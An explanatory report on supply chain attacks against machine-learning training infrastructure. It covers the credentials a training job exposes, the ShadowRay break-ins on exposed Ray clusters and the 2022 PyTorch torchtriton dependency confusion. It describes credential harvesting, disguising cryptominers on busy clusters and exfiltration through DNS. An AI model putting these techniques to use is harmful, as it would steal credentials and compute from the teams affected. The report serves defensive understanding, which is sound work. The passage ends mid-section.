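# Software supply chain attacks on machine-learning training infrastructure

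## What a training run installs and which credentials it can reach

In a software supply chain attack, the attacker tampers with a library, build tool or downloaded model that the victim trusts and installs during normal work. In machine learning, the target is often a training environment, which consists of the machines, accounts, storage and software that a team uses to prepare data and to train, evaluate and save models. Attackers have planted malicious code in several libraries that these environments install, or in the packages they depend on, including test builds of the PyTorch framework in 2022, the Ultralytics computer-vision library in 2024 and PyTorch Lightning in 2026.

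A training environment contains several things worth stealing. GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of training, are expensive to rent, and an intruder can use them at the victim's expense. The training data may be private. Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A training job also needs credentials to fetch its inputs and store its results. A credential is a secret that proves identity to a system, such as a password, API key, access token or SSH key. Credentials appeal to attackers partly because some keep working long after the job has finished and the rented machine is gone.

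### One fine-tuning job, from launch to saved model

Few organisations train a large language model from scratch. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes the usual alternative, fine-tuning, in which a team adapts a model that someone else has trained, using a smaller dataset. The team often starts with an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights for download.

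SkyPilot's *Fairseq2* is a worked example of such a job. SkyPilot is a launcher that rents GPU machines from a cloud provider, copies files to them and starts the training program. The example fine-tunes the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, a dataset for mathematical reasoning, using Meta's training toolkit fairseq2. Most of the setup steps fetch something from the internet.

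The machine first needs an operating system and GPU software. Many teams get these from a container image, a packaged file system that behaves the same way on any machine. In the University of Virginia's course page *Install transformers and datasets packages*, students load a ready-made PyTorch container and add more packages to it. Images consist of layers, each of which adds files to the layer beneath. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) reports a TensorFlow image with 39 layers and a compressed size of 2.67 GB. An image may also combine packages from several registries, in which case no single file lists everything inside, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.

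The job then fetches code and Python packages. The SkyPilot example copies the toolkit's source code from the main branch of a GitHub repository, so the job gets whatever that branch holds when it runs. It installs PyTorch from PyTorch's own package index and a nightly build of fairseq2 from an index that Meta runs. The client for Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models and datasets, comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry that supplies most Python libraries. The example specifies an exact version only for PyTorch.

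Loose version requirements like these are common in tutorials. In a second guide, SkyPilot shows how to fine-tune OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on four machines with eight GPUs each. Of the seven Python packages named in the setup, three have a minimum version, three have no version, and one points to an exact revision of its source code. Given a minimum version or none, the installer normally picks the newest release that fits. A job may therefore install a malicious release uploaded only hours earlier, even if the team hasn't changed its code. Pinning prevents this by fixing a dependency to one exact version or to the cryptographic hash of one exact file.

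The job now downloads the base model and the dataset, both from Hugging Face. Llama is a gated model, which means Meta must approve each user, so the job has to present a Hugging Face token. Some model file formats can carry code that runs when a program loads them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, a 2025 study of security issues that developers reported in AI projects, quotes one user of Hugging Face's transformers library who called its automatic downloads a "security hole".

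Throughout the run, the launcher, or job scheduler, decides which machine runs which part of the job, passes secrets to the training program and restarts work after a failure. On a shared cluster, Kubernetes or Slurm does much of this. According to SkyPilot's *Advanced Configuration*, when a team supplies its own container image, SkyPilot starts the container with settings that users cannot override. Under these settings, the container shares the host machine's network, receives an extra administrative privilege and runs without AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs can do.

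While the model trains, the script sends its progress to an experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases or MLflow, which stores the settings and results of each run. The script also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights. In a Weights & Biases guide, the job receives the tracker's API key as a secret, and a cloud storage bucket appears as an ordinary folder. Any code in the job with permission to write to that folder can write to the bucket.

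A person may start all this by hand, but many teams leave it to a CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) system, which automatically tests, builds and publishes software. A CI/CD job runs on a machine called a runner. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, CI/CD systems hold credentials for package, model and container registries and for production clusters, and a single system may build the images, publish the Python packages, export the checkpoints and deploy the result.

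### Kinds of dependency, and how many there are

A dependency is outside software that a program needs. The term also fits the other outside components that enter a training job:

- direct libraries, which the team's own code or setup file names
- transitive libraries, which other libraries require
- build tools, which install packages, compile code or assemble images
- container images
- models and datasets
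- cluster software, including the launcher, the scheduler and the GPU drivers

Almost any installation includes transitive libraries as well as direct ones. Installing TRL, a Hugging Face library for fine-tuning language models, also installs transformers, accelerate and datasets, and transformers in turn brings in PyTorch, according to the TRL documentation on Mintlify. A package list on Hugging Face from one small fine-tuning environment includes PyTorch and transformers, along with two time-zone databases, a parser for web-page selectors and a utility that moves files to the recycle bin.

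The number of packages depends on whether transitive dependencies are counted. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) examined the code repositories of 52 open language models. Thirty had a dependency file, with 11.9 entries on average. Across all 52, the code imported 388 different packages from outside Python's standard library, most of which appeared in only one repository. These are direct dependencies. As a baseline for transitive ones, *PyPitfall* (2025) covers 378,573 PyPI packages and reports an average of 2.6 direct and 129.6 transitive dependencies per package. The transitive figure counts a package every time it appears in the dependency tree, so the number of distinct packages is lower.

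The largest count comes from Cesarano and Monperrus, who assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. No single training job installs all of these packages, since the stack runs from data collection to serving the finished model and spans six package ecosystems. But the count omits GPU drivers that load at run time and the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components. Transitive packages add nearly four lines of code for every line in the 48 projects.

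Many language-model packages also depend on the same few libraries. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped 13,486 packages related to language models and found that a flaw in the transformers library could directly or indirectly affect more than 1,300 others. An attacker who controls such a library can reach the teams that use it without knowing who they are.

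*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces 409 upstream artifacts behind Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model, through as many as eight steps. These artifacts matter because upstream data or models can alter what the final model learns. They do not add chances for code to run on the machines of a team that fine-tunes Olmo, because the team does not download them.

### The credentials within reach

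The job must authenticate to several services. The table lists the credentials that a fine-tuning job or its CI/CD pipeline commonly holds. Each credential's access depends on the permissions the team gave it.

| Credential | What it can open | Usual way into the job |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud role | Storage, machines and secrets that the role's permissions cover | Metadata service |
| Storage keys | Datasets and checkpoints, including model weights | File in the home directory, or environment variable |
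| Model-hub token | Gated and private models; with write access, the power to replace them | Environment variable, then a file after login |
| Experiment-tracker key | Run histories, settings and sometimes training data | Environment variable |
| Git token | Private source code; with write access, the power to change it | Environment variable, file or CI/CD system |
| Package-publishing token | New releases of the team's own libraries | CI/CD secret store |
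| AI-provider key | Model calls at the team's expense | Environment variable or settings file |

Environment variables are short pieces of text that the launcher passes to a program when it starts. Any program that the first one starts normally inherits a copy, which is convenient but also spreads any secrets the variables contain. SkyPilot's Llama example passes the Hugging Face token as an environment variable and then logs in with it, which saves the token to a file in the home directory.

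Command-line tools often keep credentials in local files. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publicly documents the standard credentials file for its tools, so malware authors can learn where to look. Launchers can copy this file to a rented machine. SkyPilot's *Advanced Configurations*, in a 2024 version, described uploading the user's local cloud credential files as the default for AWS machines. The alternative was to give the machine a cloud role, an identity with its own permissions and short-lived credentials. If an administrator launches the job, the uploaded files may give access to far more than one training run needs.

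A cloud machine with a role gets its credentials from the metadata service, at an address that only programs on that machine can reach. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes how a program sends a request naming the role and receives an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. AWS automatically provides new credentials at least five minutes before the old ones expire. Its software libraries fetch the credentials automatically, so a training script can open a storage bucket without a password in its code.

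As AWS explains, the service removed the need to write long-lived credentials into each machine. But its protection depends on accepting requests only from within the machine. AWS warns that neither authentication nor cryptography protects the metadata and that access extends to "potentially any software running on the instance" (quoted in the blogger PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration*, 2023). Version 2 of the service requires a program to obtain a session token before it asks for anything else. This makes it harder for an outsider to trick a web server into forwarding a request, but malicious code already on the machine can obtain the token itself.

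The remaining route is a secret store, a service that gives passwords and keys to programs with the right identity. It keeps secrets out of files, but if a job's cloud role can read the store, any code the job loads may be able to read it too, so one stolen credential can expose many more. According to Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026), the malware in PyTorch Lightning used all of these routes, searching environment variables, credential files, the metadata service and the secret stores of three cloud providers.

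### Why a library can read what the job can read

Most attacks on training software rely on the fact that library code runs with the permissions of the process that loads it. When a Python script imports a library, the library's code runs in the same process as the script, so the operating system gives a progress bar library the same access as the training loop. If the script can read the Hugging Face token, write to the checkpoint bucket and contact the metadata service, so can every library it has imported, including transitive dependencies that nobody on the team has heard of.

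A container can keep a malicious library away from other work on the same machine, but the job needs its own credentials inside the container, so the library can reach them too. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a copy, but the library can still use them during the run, and a fine-tuning run may last hours or days.

Package code can run at three points. The first is installation, when some packages run a build script. Ready-built Python packages, known as wheels, skip that step. The second is import, when the training script loads the library, which is how the PyTorch Lightning malware started. The third is each time the Python interpreter starts, because a startup hook, or .pth file, can run code then even if no script imports the library. Attackers used such a hook in the LiteLLM library in March 2026.

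The credentials that malicious code can reach depend partly on when it runs. A build script may run on a CI/CD runner that holds publishing tokens but has no GPU or training data. Code that runs on import is more likely to run on the training machine, where the weights are stored. A startup hook can run in either place, whenever Python starts in the affected installation.

### Evidence that AI developers leak credentials

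Attackers do not always need malware to obtain these credentials, because developers sometimes publish them by accident. In 2025, the cloud-security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Its *Exposure Report* left out the few companies with no GitHub presence and found verified leaks at 65% of the rest. Wiz does not say exactly how many companies it excluded.

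Beyond the companies' main repositories, the search covered old revisions, deleted copies of repositories, workflow logs and the personal accounts of employees and contributors. One company with a leak had no public repositories. At another, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models, and employees' Weights & Biases keys exposed the training data of many private models. Almost half of Wiz's attempts to report the leaks failed to reach the company or got no answer.

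Wiz sells security products and had no comparison group, so the 65% figure does not show that AI companies are more careless than other software firms, and it does not count thefts. The individual cases are more informative because they show that a single token of the kind an ordinary training job uses can give access to about 1,000 private models.

Attackers can also get such tokens through weak CI/CD settings. Mitiga's *Inside the AI Supply Chain* (2026) analyzed 10,000 open-source AI repositories and found critical or high-severity weaknesses in the GitHub workflows of 70%. In 68.4%, the workflows used third-party components without pinning them, and in 42.7% they gave GitHub's automatic access token more permissions than it needed. Mitiga is also a security vendor, and its figures cover weaknesses that attackers might exploit, without estimating how many attackers did.

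### How a training job differs from a web server

Much of this applies to any server. A web application also loads hundreds of packages, its libraries also inherit its permissions, and on a cloud machine it may use the same metadata service.

Zhang and colleagues compared the 100 most-downloaded machine-learning containers on Docker Hub, a public registry, with the 100 most-downloaded general ones, and found the machine-learning containers at least ten times larger. They then tested 15 machine-learning containers on training, tuning and serving tasks. Files the task never used made up as much as 80% of a container's size and accounted for 66% to 99% of its known vulnerabilities. Malicious code that runs only on import would not run if the job never imports the library, but code in the library's startup hook still would.

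A training run may also start by downloading several gigabytes of model weights from a stranger's account, which a web server does not usually do. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* groups reported security issues into four themes: code and dependencies, which would be familiar to any web developer, and models and data.

There is less evidence for claims about how carefully people run this software. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes much AI infrastructure software as young, quick to change and "operated outside hardened production environments", but gives no measurements to support this. SkyPilot's container settings are an example of loose isolation, though they are the defaults of only one product. Given how training jobs work, it is also plausible that they hold broader credentials than web servers do, and that stolen data is harder to spot among their large, routine transfers of datasets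 and checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues measured files, not permissions or network traffic, so their results cannot confirm or rule out either idea.

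## ShadowRay: what intruders took from exposed training clusters

Ray is open-source software that spreads a training job over many machines. Since September 2023 or earlier, attackers have broken into clusters of machines running Ray, often to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Oligo named these attacks ShadowRay. The attackers sent commands to a control interface that was open to the internet and required no login, rather than poisoning a package. But a malicious library on the same machines could reach the same credentials, data and GPUs, and the ShadowRay reports are the most detailed public record of what an intruder finds there.

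### Why Ray accepted commands from strangers

Ray splits a program's work among a cluster of machines, called nodes, and decides which node runs which part. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild* lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users, citing Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. Developers submit programs through the Jobs interface, which runs alongside the dashboard, a web page where they follow the cluster's work.

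Ray is designed to run whatever code it receives. According to the *Security* page of Ray's documentation, anyone who can reach the dashboard or the Jobs interface over the network can run arbitrary code on the cluster. The maintainers expected whoever deployed Ray to keep outsiders away with firewalls and closed networks, and the open-source version had no built-in login until November 2025. Oligo found that many ready-made setups on GitHub, along with Ray's official Kubernetes guide, made the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network connections, which exposes it to the internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall.

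In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth was the missing login, which entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) called it "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". The company argued that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is already entitled to run code there. It also feared that users would trust a built-in login and neglect to secure the network around it, but promised to add one later as an extra layer of defence.

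The argument holds for a cluster on a closed network, but many clusters were not on closed networks. The dispute made these harder to find, because many security scanners skip vulnerabilities labeled "disputed". Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) database had no entry for this vulnerability when Oligo checked in March 2024. OSV's entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), now includes both the 9.8 score and Anyscale's objection.

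### The break-ins of 2023 and 2024

Oligo published its findings in March 2024. A Ray dashboard displays past jobs, so the researchers could read commands that intruders had run. They found cryptocurrency miners and reverse shells, which are connections that a compromised machine opens to an attacker to receive commands. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 in a mining pool, where miners combine their computing power and share the proceeds.

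The machines held most of the kinds of credentials that a fine-tuning job uses, and several others. Oligo found tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack, passwords for production databases, keys to Stripe payment accounts, and SSH keys for other machines in the same cluster. Some of the Hugging Face tokens let their holder overwrite existing models. Many clusters ran as root, the account with no restrictions, and in one case Ray's Kubernetes software had administrator permissions over the system that managed the machines.

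The number of clusters the attackers entered is uncertain. Oligo reported thousands of compromised servers and also hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many nodes. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted only 315 affected hosts worldwide on March 28, 2024 (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). The figures may be compatible, because a cluster normally has one dashboard however many nodes it has, but Censys did not establish how many of the 315 hosts had intruders. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, relies on Oligo and adds no count of its own.

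The oldest trace was a reverse shell from September 5, 2023, almost three months before the vulnerability became public. Oligo concluded that attackers had used some machines for "at least 7 months", though its report came slightly less than seven months after that date. The first miner it noticed dated from February 21, 2024. These dates show how long attackers had been exploiting Ray, but are little evidence of how long a typical machine stayed compromised.

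### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a larger campaign by different attackers. It put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000 in one passage and over 200,000 in another, up from a few thousand in the earlier campaign. Some were honeypots, decoy machines that researchers run to attract attackers, but Oligo did not say how many, so the total is not a count of real training clusters or of victims.

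The campaign spread largely by itself. The attackers sent a harmless test command to Ray dashboards across the internet, and each machine that ran it revealed that it was open by contacting a server. They then submitted a job that used Ray's own scheduler to start malware on every node. Compromised clusters then searched for more exposed dashboards. Every 15 minutes the malware fetched updates from an account on GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab removed the account on November 5, and by November 10 the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on November 17, and they opened a new account within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz thought the operation might have begun in September 2024.

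One compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes, which would cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent on demand. The attackers mined cryptocurrency and ranked first among more than 100 miners in one pool. They also shut down rival groups' mining software on the same machines and used some clusters to flood other servers with connections. Credentials they took from job environment variables and configuration files gave full control of a MySQL database behind a production application. A network folder on another victim's server held a 240 GB compressed archive containing source code, models and datasets.

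### Changes to Ray and the attacks of 2026

Anyscale first responded to the break-ins by releasing a program that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster's ports. It introduced the program in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, published after Oligo contacted the company in 2024. A clean result does not guarantee that the ports are unreachable, because a firewall may forward traffic from a different port. Anyscale also said that its own hosted clusters already required a login.

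Open-source Ray got a login two years after it was promised. On November 21, 2025, three days after Oligo's second report, Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, announced a shared secret token that every request to a cluster must carry. Saglam, who works at Anyscale, said users would have to opt out of the feature, but it was off by default in the released version, 2.52.0 (GitLab, *CVE-2025-34351*, 2025). It was still optional in August 2026. According to the Ray guide to token authentication, version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters on a developer's own machine, with some exceptions, and version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters.

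The login addresses the route the ShadowRay attackers used. It does much less against a malicious library. By default, Ray keeps the token in an unencrypted file in the user's home directory, where the library can normally read it. The token also never expires.

Attacks continued after Ray added the login. From December 2025, a group called TeamPCP broke into exposed Ray dashboards and several other kinds of cloud service. Morag (2026), in *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape*, lists data theft, extortion and ransomware among the group's aims, as well as cryptocurrency mining.

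On August 17, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. This attack can work even when the Ray dashboard is not exposed to the internet. If a developer runs an old version of Ray on a laptop and visits a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari, the page can reach Ray through the browser and run commands on the laptop, according to *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026). Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw.

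### What intruders took and what they could have taken

Oligo wrote that the compromised servers had "leaked" a trove of sensitive information, but for much of it, the published evidence shows only that an intruder could have read it.

| Item | Evidence of theft or use | Evidence of access only |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Running miners and mining-pool rankings, in both campaigns | |
| Password hashes | Successful reads of the system password file in job histories, 2024 | |
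| Database credentials | Theft of MySQL credentials, 2025 | Production passwords on exposed machines, 2024 |
| Cloud credentials | | Searches for AWS credentials, 2025; privileged cloud access on many clusters |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and Stripe tokens | | Tokens on exposed machines, 2024 |
| Models, source code and datasets | | Files on compromised machines, including the 240 GB archive |

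Password hashes are scrambled versions of passwords, which an attacker can try to reverse by guessing. The table probably understates the theft. An intruder with a reverse shell can copy a token or a file without submitting another job, so the copying may not appear in the job history. Oligo also published no network logs that would show which files left the machines. The reports do not establish that ShadowRay attackers stole model weights, though on some machines nothing described in the reports would have prevented it.

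### What stolen GPU time is worth

Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, valued the machines that attackers might have compromised by March 2024 at almost a billion dollars. It cited AWS's charge for a GPU machine, which could reach $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour. At that rate, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. Oligo did not publish its machine count or the rest of the calculation, and some of the GPUs it found were cheaper models. The estimate is based on the price of renting the hardware and does not measure what victims lost or thieves earned.

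Training clusters often use machines with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a reserved machine of this kind at $41.528 an hour in its US regions, up from $31.464 in March 2025. By October the price was $47.757, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a guide updated that month. At that price, one machine costs about $1,146 a day.

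Other rental prices differ widely. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge* listed the same machine at $55.04 an hour without a reservation in May 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an October index of per-GPU prices for completed rentals from smaller, specialised cloud companies.

A thief could mine cryptocurrency with the GPUs or rent them out. In August 2026, Miningboard's *Nvidia H100 NVL*, which covers a close variant of the chip, listed about $6.82 a day for mining a coin called Pearl and $57.81 a day for renting out the GPU. Kryptex's *NVIDIA H100 80GB HBM3* listed a year's mining profit as $706 per GPU, assuming the miner always chose the most profitable coin. The table multiplies each figure by eight.

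| Eight H100 GPUs for one day | Amount |
|---|---|
| Owner's cost: AWS without a reservation, May 2026 | $1,321 |
| Owner's cost: AWS with a reservation, October 2026 | $1,146 |
| Owner's cost: smaller cloud companies, October 2026 | $526 |
| Thief's income: renting the GPUs out, August 2026 | $462 |
| Thief's income: mining Pearl, August 2026 | $55 |
| Thief's income: mining, average over a year | $15 |

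On these figures, a miner earns between one and five cents for each dollar that the owner pays AWS for the reserved machine. Kryptex deducts the cost of electricity, which a thief does not pay, so a thief would earn slightly more. The table also leaves out mining on the machine's CPUs, which many ShadowRay miners used. Mining income can change within weeks. In *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush*, NewMaxx (2026) reposted a late-May headline that put the daily revenue of an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, at $17.19, half its April level.

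Renting out the GPUs appears to pay far better than mining, but $462 is optimistic because it requires a customer for every hour of the day and Miningboard based its price on a single listing. A thief would also have to hide where the machine came from and might lose access to it at any moment. Mining needs no customers, and a program can start it on thousands of machines at once.

The owner pays the rent whether or not an intruder uses the machine, so the loss is the work the machine would otherwise have done. If a cryptocurrency miner takes 60% of a busy machine's capacity, the owner loses about $688 a day through slower training or extra rental time. If the machine was reserved but would have been idle, the loss could be close to zero.

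### Why a busy cluster hides a miner

On many web servers, load rises and falls with the number of visitors, so a processor running at full power all night is a warning sign. Training is meant to keep GPUs fully occupied for hours or days, so an alarm for high load would go off during every normal run. The heat, power use and rental bill from an intruder's job would look normal too. On a shared cluster, each team may also assume that an unfamiliar job belongs to another team.

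Ray makes malicious work harder to detect because it arrives as a job through the same interface as legitimate work, and Ray does not check what a job is for. In the 2025 campaign, a script measured a cluster's processors and GPUs and requested 60% of them, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. The attackers did not always keep to that limit, and Lumelsky and Elbaz saw several clusters with their processors at 99%.

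The attackers also disguised the miners by naming them after Linux system processes or Python, which one would expect to see on a training machine. They encrypted the traffic to the mining pool so that it resembled ordinary web browsing. One cluster looked idle on Ray's dashboard, which showed the GPUs as 0% busy while a program held 23.9 GB of GPU memory.

Administrators can also use that mismatch to catch a miner, by comparing Ray's figures with those from the GPU driver, and both with the list of jobs the team knows it started. In its two reports, Oligo did not measure how long owners took to notice an intruder, so the claim that misuse is harder to spot on training clusters than on other servers is an inference from how the clusters work and from the attackers' efforts to blend in.

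## PyTorch nightly builds, 2022: a public package installed in place of a private one

A malicious dependency can reach a machine behind a firewall because the machine itself downloads it, whereas the ShadowRay attackers needed a cluster that accepted connections from the internet. In late December 2022, some people who installed nightly builds of PyTorch also received a package called torchtriton that someone outside the project had uploaded. It contained a program that copied SSH keys and other files. This was one of the first widely reported attacks on a major training framework through its dependencies.

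Besides stable releases, PyTorch publishes nightly builds, which contain the newest code and usually come out daily. The team learned of the fake package at about 4:40 pm GMT on December 30, according to the notice PyTorch (2022) published the next day. Anyone who had used pip, Python's standard installer, to install a nightly build on Linux since December 25 might have the fake package.

### How pip chose the wrong package

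The nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, a version of the GPU programming tool Triton. PyTorch kept it on its own package index and had not registered the name on PyPI, so anyone could register it there. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change Python's packaging standards, uses the incident as an example of dependency confusion, an attack in which the user expects a package from one index and the installer fetches a different package with the same name from another.

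The installation went wrong in these steps:

1. The user asked pip for a nightly build and gave it the address of PyTorch's index to use alongside PyPI.
2. pip found that the build required torchtriton. The requirement named the package but not the index it should come from.
3. pip put the torchtriton files from both indexes into a single list.
4. It removed any files that did not suit the machine or the requirement.
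5. It installed the best match left on the list, which usually means the highest version number.

Suppose, using made-up version numbers, that PyTorch's index offers torchtriton 2.0.0 and a stranger uploads torchtriton 3.0.0 to PyPI. If the nightly build accepts version 2.0.0 or newer, pip installs the stranger's 3.0.0. The stranger does not need a password for PyTorch's index or access to its source code.

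When pip searches several indexes, it gives none of them precedence. It compares the versions from every index and takes the best one, a rule that *PEP 766* (Sarahan, 2024) calls "version priority." PyTorch incorrectly wrote in its explanation of the attack that PyPI "takes precedence" over other indexes. An attacker can get a malicious package installed by giving it a high enough version number.

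The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities already listed this behaviour as *CVE-2018-20225*. The entry includes the objection that pip works as intended and that users are responsible for adding extra indexes safely. Anyscale made much the same argument about Ray's missing login.

### What the program collected

The fake package also contained the functions that PyTorch normally used, according to Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project*, so a user's code could keep working while the malicious program ran. PyTorch found that the program collected:

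- the machine's name, the username, the current folder and the addresses of the DNS servers it used
- all environment variables
- the user's Git settings and the contents of the folder that holds SSH keys
- the first 1,000 files in the home directory
- two system files, one that lists known network hosts and one that lists user accounts

Dark Reading reported that the program took password hashes, but the list of accounts contains neither passwords nor hashes, as Ducklin pointed out in *PyTorch*, an analysis for the security company Sophos.

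The environment variables were probably the most valuable data for anyone interested in training jobs, since they often hold model-hub tokens and experiment-tracker keys. SSH keys could give access to other machines in a cluster. It is less clear whether the program took the credential files that cloud tools and the Hugging Face client save in the home directory, usually in hidden folders. Ducklin noted that PyTorch had not explained how the program chose its first 1,000 files or whether it included hidden ones.

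The program skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, which excludes the weights of almost any useful model. PyTorch's list does not mention the metadata service, so cloud credentials that a job got only from there may not have been stolen, unless the job had copied them into an environment variable or a small file.

### How the data left through DNS

The program sent the data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to find the numerical address for a name such as a website's. The owner of a domain chooses which DNS server answers lookups for names within it. If a program looks up "secret.attacker.example", the owner of "attacker.example" can read the word "secret" in the request, even if no machine has that name. Malware can use many such lookups to send out a file piece by piece.

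Ducklin took the program apart and found that it compressed the data and then encrypted it. The program then converted the result into letters and digits, cut this text into pieces, and looked up each piece as a name within a domain registered on December 21.

DNS is slow for this purpose because each part of a name holds only about 60 characters. An incompressible file just under the size limit would fill more than 2,000 of these parts. Ducklin guessed that the program limited the number and size of files to avoid making a suspicious number of lookups.

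Sending data out through DNS helps an attacker because some networks filter other outgoing traffic but leave DNS alone. A training machine needs DNS to find its storage and model hub, so its owner can't turn it off. The owner can, however, make every machine use the organisation's own DNS server and log the lookups. The malware used a particular outside server, so a firewall rule blocking outside DNS servers might have stopped it. Even if the lookups got through, a log would show requests for the registrant's domain.

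The encryption gave victims little protection because the program contained the key, which was the same for everyone. Anyone who recorded the lookups in transit could decode them.

### Who was exposed

Users of PyTorch's stable releases were safe. Ducklin guessed that most PyTorch users were unaffected, either because they did not use nightly builds or were not working over the holidays. But he warned that people who install nightly builds include developers of PyTorch and of applications that use it, and that these developers may hold keys to build, test and production servers.

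The malicious program ran when Python code imported the triton package, not when the package was installed. The PyTorch team said that importing it "requires explicit code to do and is not PyTorch's default behavior". The program therefore stole nothing from machines that installed a nightly build but never imported triton. If the attacker had put the same program in PyTorch's main package, almost every script that used PyTorch would have run it.

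A library that imported triton could trigger the malware even if the user's own script did not import it. PyTorch's new compiler used Triton to produce GPU code, and a post in the PyTorch forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* called TorchDynamo, one part of that compiler, an important reason to try the nightly builds. Some of the people most interested in the new builds were therefore also the most likely to trigger the malware.

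Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reported that more than 2,300 developers had downloaded the package in the week to January 1. ReversingLabs quoted a commenter who put the number of installations at about 2,500. Neither figure measures how many machines imported triton and lost data. Download statistics count files rather than people, and an automated test system may download the same package many times. A single download can also reach many machines if a team builds it into a container image.

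PyTorch gave users a command to check for the malicious file. A positive result meant that the machine had the package, but did not show whether the program had run. The cautious course was to replace every SSH key and token on the machine.

### The registrant's explanation

The person who registered torchtriton on PyPI claimed to be a security researcher. According to TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise*, the registrant apologised, said all the data had been deleted, and claimed to have reported the problem on December 29 to Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, created PyTorch. The registrant also claimed to have offered Facebook the package name and to have sent reports to other affected companies through HackerOne, a service that pays researchers for finding flaws.

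Some evidence supports this account. The fake package's PyPI page described it as "not the real torchtriton package" and gave the address of the real one, according to Security Affairs' *PyTorch compromised to demonstrate dependency confusion attack on Python environments*. A thief would have little reason to add that. A notice on the domain that received the data also described the project as research.

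But that notice told victims that the program sent "metadata" such as the machine's name and current folder, when it also sent private keys and personal files. The registrant said that in earlier research, machine names had often not been enough to identify a vulnerable company. That might justify collecting a few more details about the machine, but SSH keys are of little use for identifying a company. BleepingComputer, as quoted by ReversingLabs, reported that the program also disguised its code and tried to avoid running in the virtual machines that analysts use to study malware. By PyTorch's dates, people could still install the package the day after the registrant claimed to have reported it.

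The registrant's claim to have been doing research is plausible, but the promise to delete the data is much harder to rely on. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* noted that nobody had verified the registrant's claim and advised victims to revoke their secrets. Even an honest registrant could not have deleted copies of the DNS traffic that others had made.

### Renaming the package and checking its source

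PyTorch removed the nightly builds that depended on torchtriton and renamed the dependency pytorch-triton. It registered a placeholder package under the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take the name. It also asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the old name.

According to adamcysec's *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, the placeholder's version number was 0.0.1. The low number matters because pip still compares versions on both indexes and would install the placeholder instead of the real package if the placeholder's number were higher. A participant in the PyTorch forum thread pointed out that NVIDIA protects its CUDA packages in the same way.

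Placeholders only work if the owner registers every name before an attacker does, and outsiders may struggle to tell who registered a placeholder. For example, the package bytedxperf-gpt-triton, which PyPI (2025) lists as a placeholder against dependency confusion, gives its author's email address as "your.email@example.com". According to the description on PyPI's *pytorch_triton_xpu* page, that name is reserved for Intel's software, but PyPI has quarantined the project until its administrators can review it.

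A team can protect itself without relying on placeholders by tying each package to one index. *Package Indexes*, from the dependency manager Pipenv, shows how to do this with PyTorch. The configuration file assigns torch to PyTorch's index, while other packages come from PyPI. Pipenv used to let users search several indexes without choosing one for each package, but deprecated that option for security reasons. The rule must also cover transitive dependencies, since most users had never asked for torchtriton by name.

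Hash pinning checks a file against a recorded cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. If the team has recorded the hash of the real torchtriton file, pip discards the stranger's file before it compares version numbers. The table applies each defence to the example with versions 2.0.0 and 3.0.0.

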